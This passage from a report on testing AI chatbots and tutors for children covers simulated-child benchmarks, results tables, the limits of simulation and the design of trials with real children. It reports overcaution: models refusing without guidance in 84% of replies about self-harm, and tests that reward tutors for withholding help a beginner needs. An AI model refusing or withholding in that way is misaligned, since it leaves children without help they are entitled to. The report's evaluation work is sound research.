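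KORA's tests are closer to childhood, with models playing children aged 7 to 17 over several turns. One risk they cover is "cognitive atrophy", which is very close to taking over. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) quotes KORA's definition, which describes outputs that "substitute for the child's own effortful thinking, exploration, or creative work". KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* applies the same method to finished products. KIDBench, a benchmark by Arif and colleagues, covers ages 7 to 11.

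| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Encouraging learning | 33.5% on average, best model 62.0% |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% on average |
| Herlin | Avoiding cognitive atrophy | 14% |
| Herlin | Avoiding one-sided attachment to the AI | 27% |
| KORA, 11 apps | Conversations with a failing grade | 47% |
| Arif and colleagues | Overall quality out of 5, no sign that the user is a child | 2.74 to 3.31 |
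| Arif and colleagues | The same, when told the child's age | At least 3.8, best model 4.98 |

These tests don't cover the newest models, and scores changed unpredictably between versions. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on keeping social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. A more capable model won't necessarily treat children better, so developers need to repeat the tests with every release.

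Telling a model that it is talking to a child helps a great deal. KORA reports an average gain of 26 points, although the gains it lists by category, from 8 to 27 points, look too low to average 26. Part of the gain in KIDBench is unsurprising, because the graders marked down language too difficult for a nine-year-old, and a model that hasn't been told about the child will write for adults. Still, the same models can clearly do better when told, which gives companies a practical reason to find out roughly how old a user is.

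Tests of tutoring quality mostly cover older pupils. In 2025 Scale AI published TutorBench, which uses nearly 1,500 high-school-level examples to test explanations, feedback and hints. No model scored above 56%. The same year, Jakub Macina and colleagues found with MathTutorBench that models good at solving maths problems were not necessarily good at teaching maths, and that tutoring got harder as conversations went on.

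Human testers can catch problems that a fixed list of criteria misses. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media's testing rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which does this kind of testing, gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates. It says they have no influence on the results, and the funding apparently did not make this review more lenient.

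### What a simulated child can't show

Tests with simulated children measure what the AI does, but they can't show whether it helps, because a simulated child doesn't learn anything. Research with real children has to establish whether the AI's responses help them understand fractions, calm down or make up with a friend.

The simulations may not behave much like children either. A model can misspell words and say it is eight but still reason like an adult. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, built simulated children at four stages of development. But *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers lack psychological tests of whether such an agent thinks like a child of its stated age. If a simulated seven-year-old understands hints that would confuse a real one, the test will overrate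 the tutor.

KORA acknowledges the problem, and also that short conversations miss attachments that build up over weeks. Its app test has 1,144 conversations, or two for each combination of app, risk and age group if they are spread evenly. That is enough to compare apps overall, but not to tell, for example, whether one app handles flattery of 11-year-olds better than another.

Even within a single chat, replies can get worse as the conversation gets longer. When Arif and colleagues let a simulated child ask follow-up questions, the quality of replies dropped by up to 0.96 points on the five-point scale. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect risks before they turn into explicit harm, but it uses single messages, which can't show a slow escalation.

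Text benchmarks also require a reply every time, so they can't reward silence. They can also push developers to withhold too much help, because a test that only deducts points for giving answers favours a tutor that never gives them, even to a beginner who needs a worked solution. Arif and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting refusals without guidance as failures. They found such refusals in 84% of replies to questions about self-harm.

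A better test would use pairs of children who send the same message, "just tell me". One child has solved four similar problems and is bored, while the other has never seen such a problem. A good tutor should ask the first for an attempt and show the second an example. If it treats them identically, it is applying a fixed rule, even if its reply looks good in either conversation alone.

Bad results from simulations are more informative than good ones. An app that records a simulated child's home address without a warning will very likely do the same with a real child's, but an app that passes may still fail with children who are bored or upset in ways nobody thought to simulate. The difference between simulated and real children is probably largest for the youngest. KORA starts at age seven. *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, from Cohere Labs Community, offers 2,312 prompts in 23 languages for younger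 children, but typed prompts are a poor substitute for a real five-year-old working on a puzzle.

### Trials with real children

To find out whether the rules help, researchers would have to randomly assign children to different versions of the same product and test the children months later. For a maths tutor, one group could use a version that follows the rules, another could use a version that answers whatever they ask, and a third could do the same practice without AI.

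Unassisted performance is the easiest outcome to measure. Pupils solve new problems on paper, without AI, at the end of term and again six months later. The second test shows whether they kept the skill.

Persistence takes more care to measure, because trying for longer isn't always better. A child who gives up on an impossible puzzle after three minutes may have realized it can't be solved. Researchers could instead use hard but solvable problems, leave the helper out of the room, and record both how long the child keeps going and whether she changes her approach.

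To measure help-seeking, researchers could let pupils ask for a clue, an example or the answer during part of the test. They would record whether a child asks when she is stuck, and whether she then solves the next similar problem alone. Fewer requests would not necessarily be a good sign, since some children avoid help they need.

Such a trial has to be large. Each group needs about 15.7/*d*² pupils for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 pupils per group, and detecting Khanmigo's yearly gain in Tennessee, which was around 0.07, takes about 3,200. If 30% of pupils miss the six-month test, the researchers should start with nearly 4,600 per group. A maths test before the trial could roughly halve these numbers, because it would account for many of the differences between pupils that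 are unrelated to the tutor. Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils would increase them.

Tests of companions need to measure different outcomes from tests of tutors. Months later, researchers could describe a new quarrel to a teenager and ask what each side might be thinking and what she could do about it. They could also ask whether she has taken any recent problem to a person, and check how often she stopped chatting when she had planned to.

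Researchers can't ethically test the rule on danger by giving some suicidal teenagers a weaker crisis response, so they have to rely on simulations, review by clinicians and records of real conversations. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products, because only the companies can currently see when a child shows distress or how her reliance on the AI changes.
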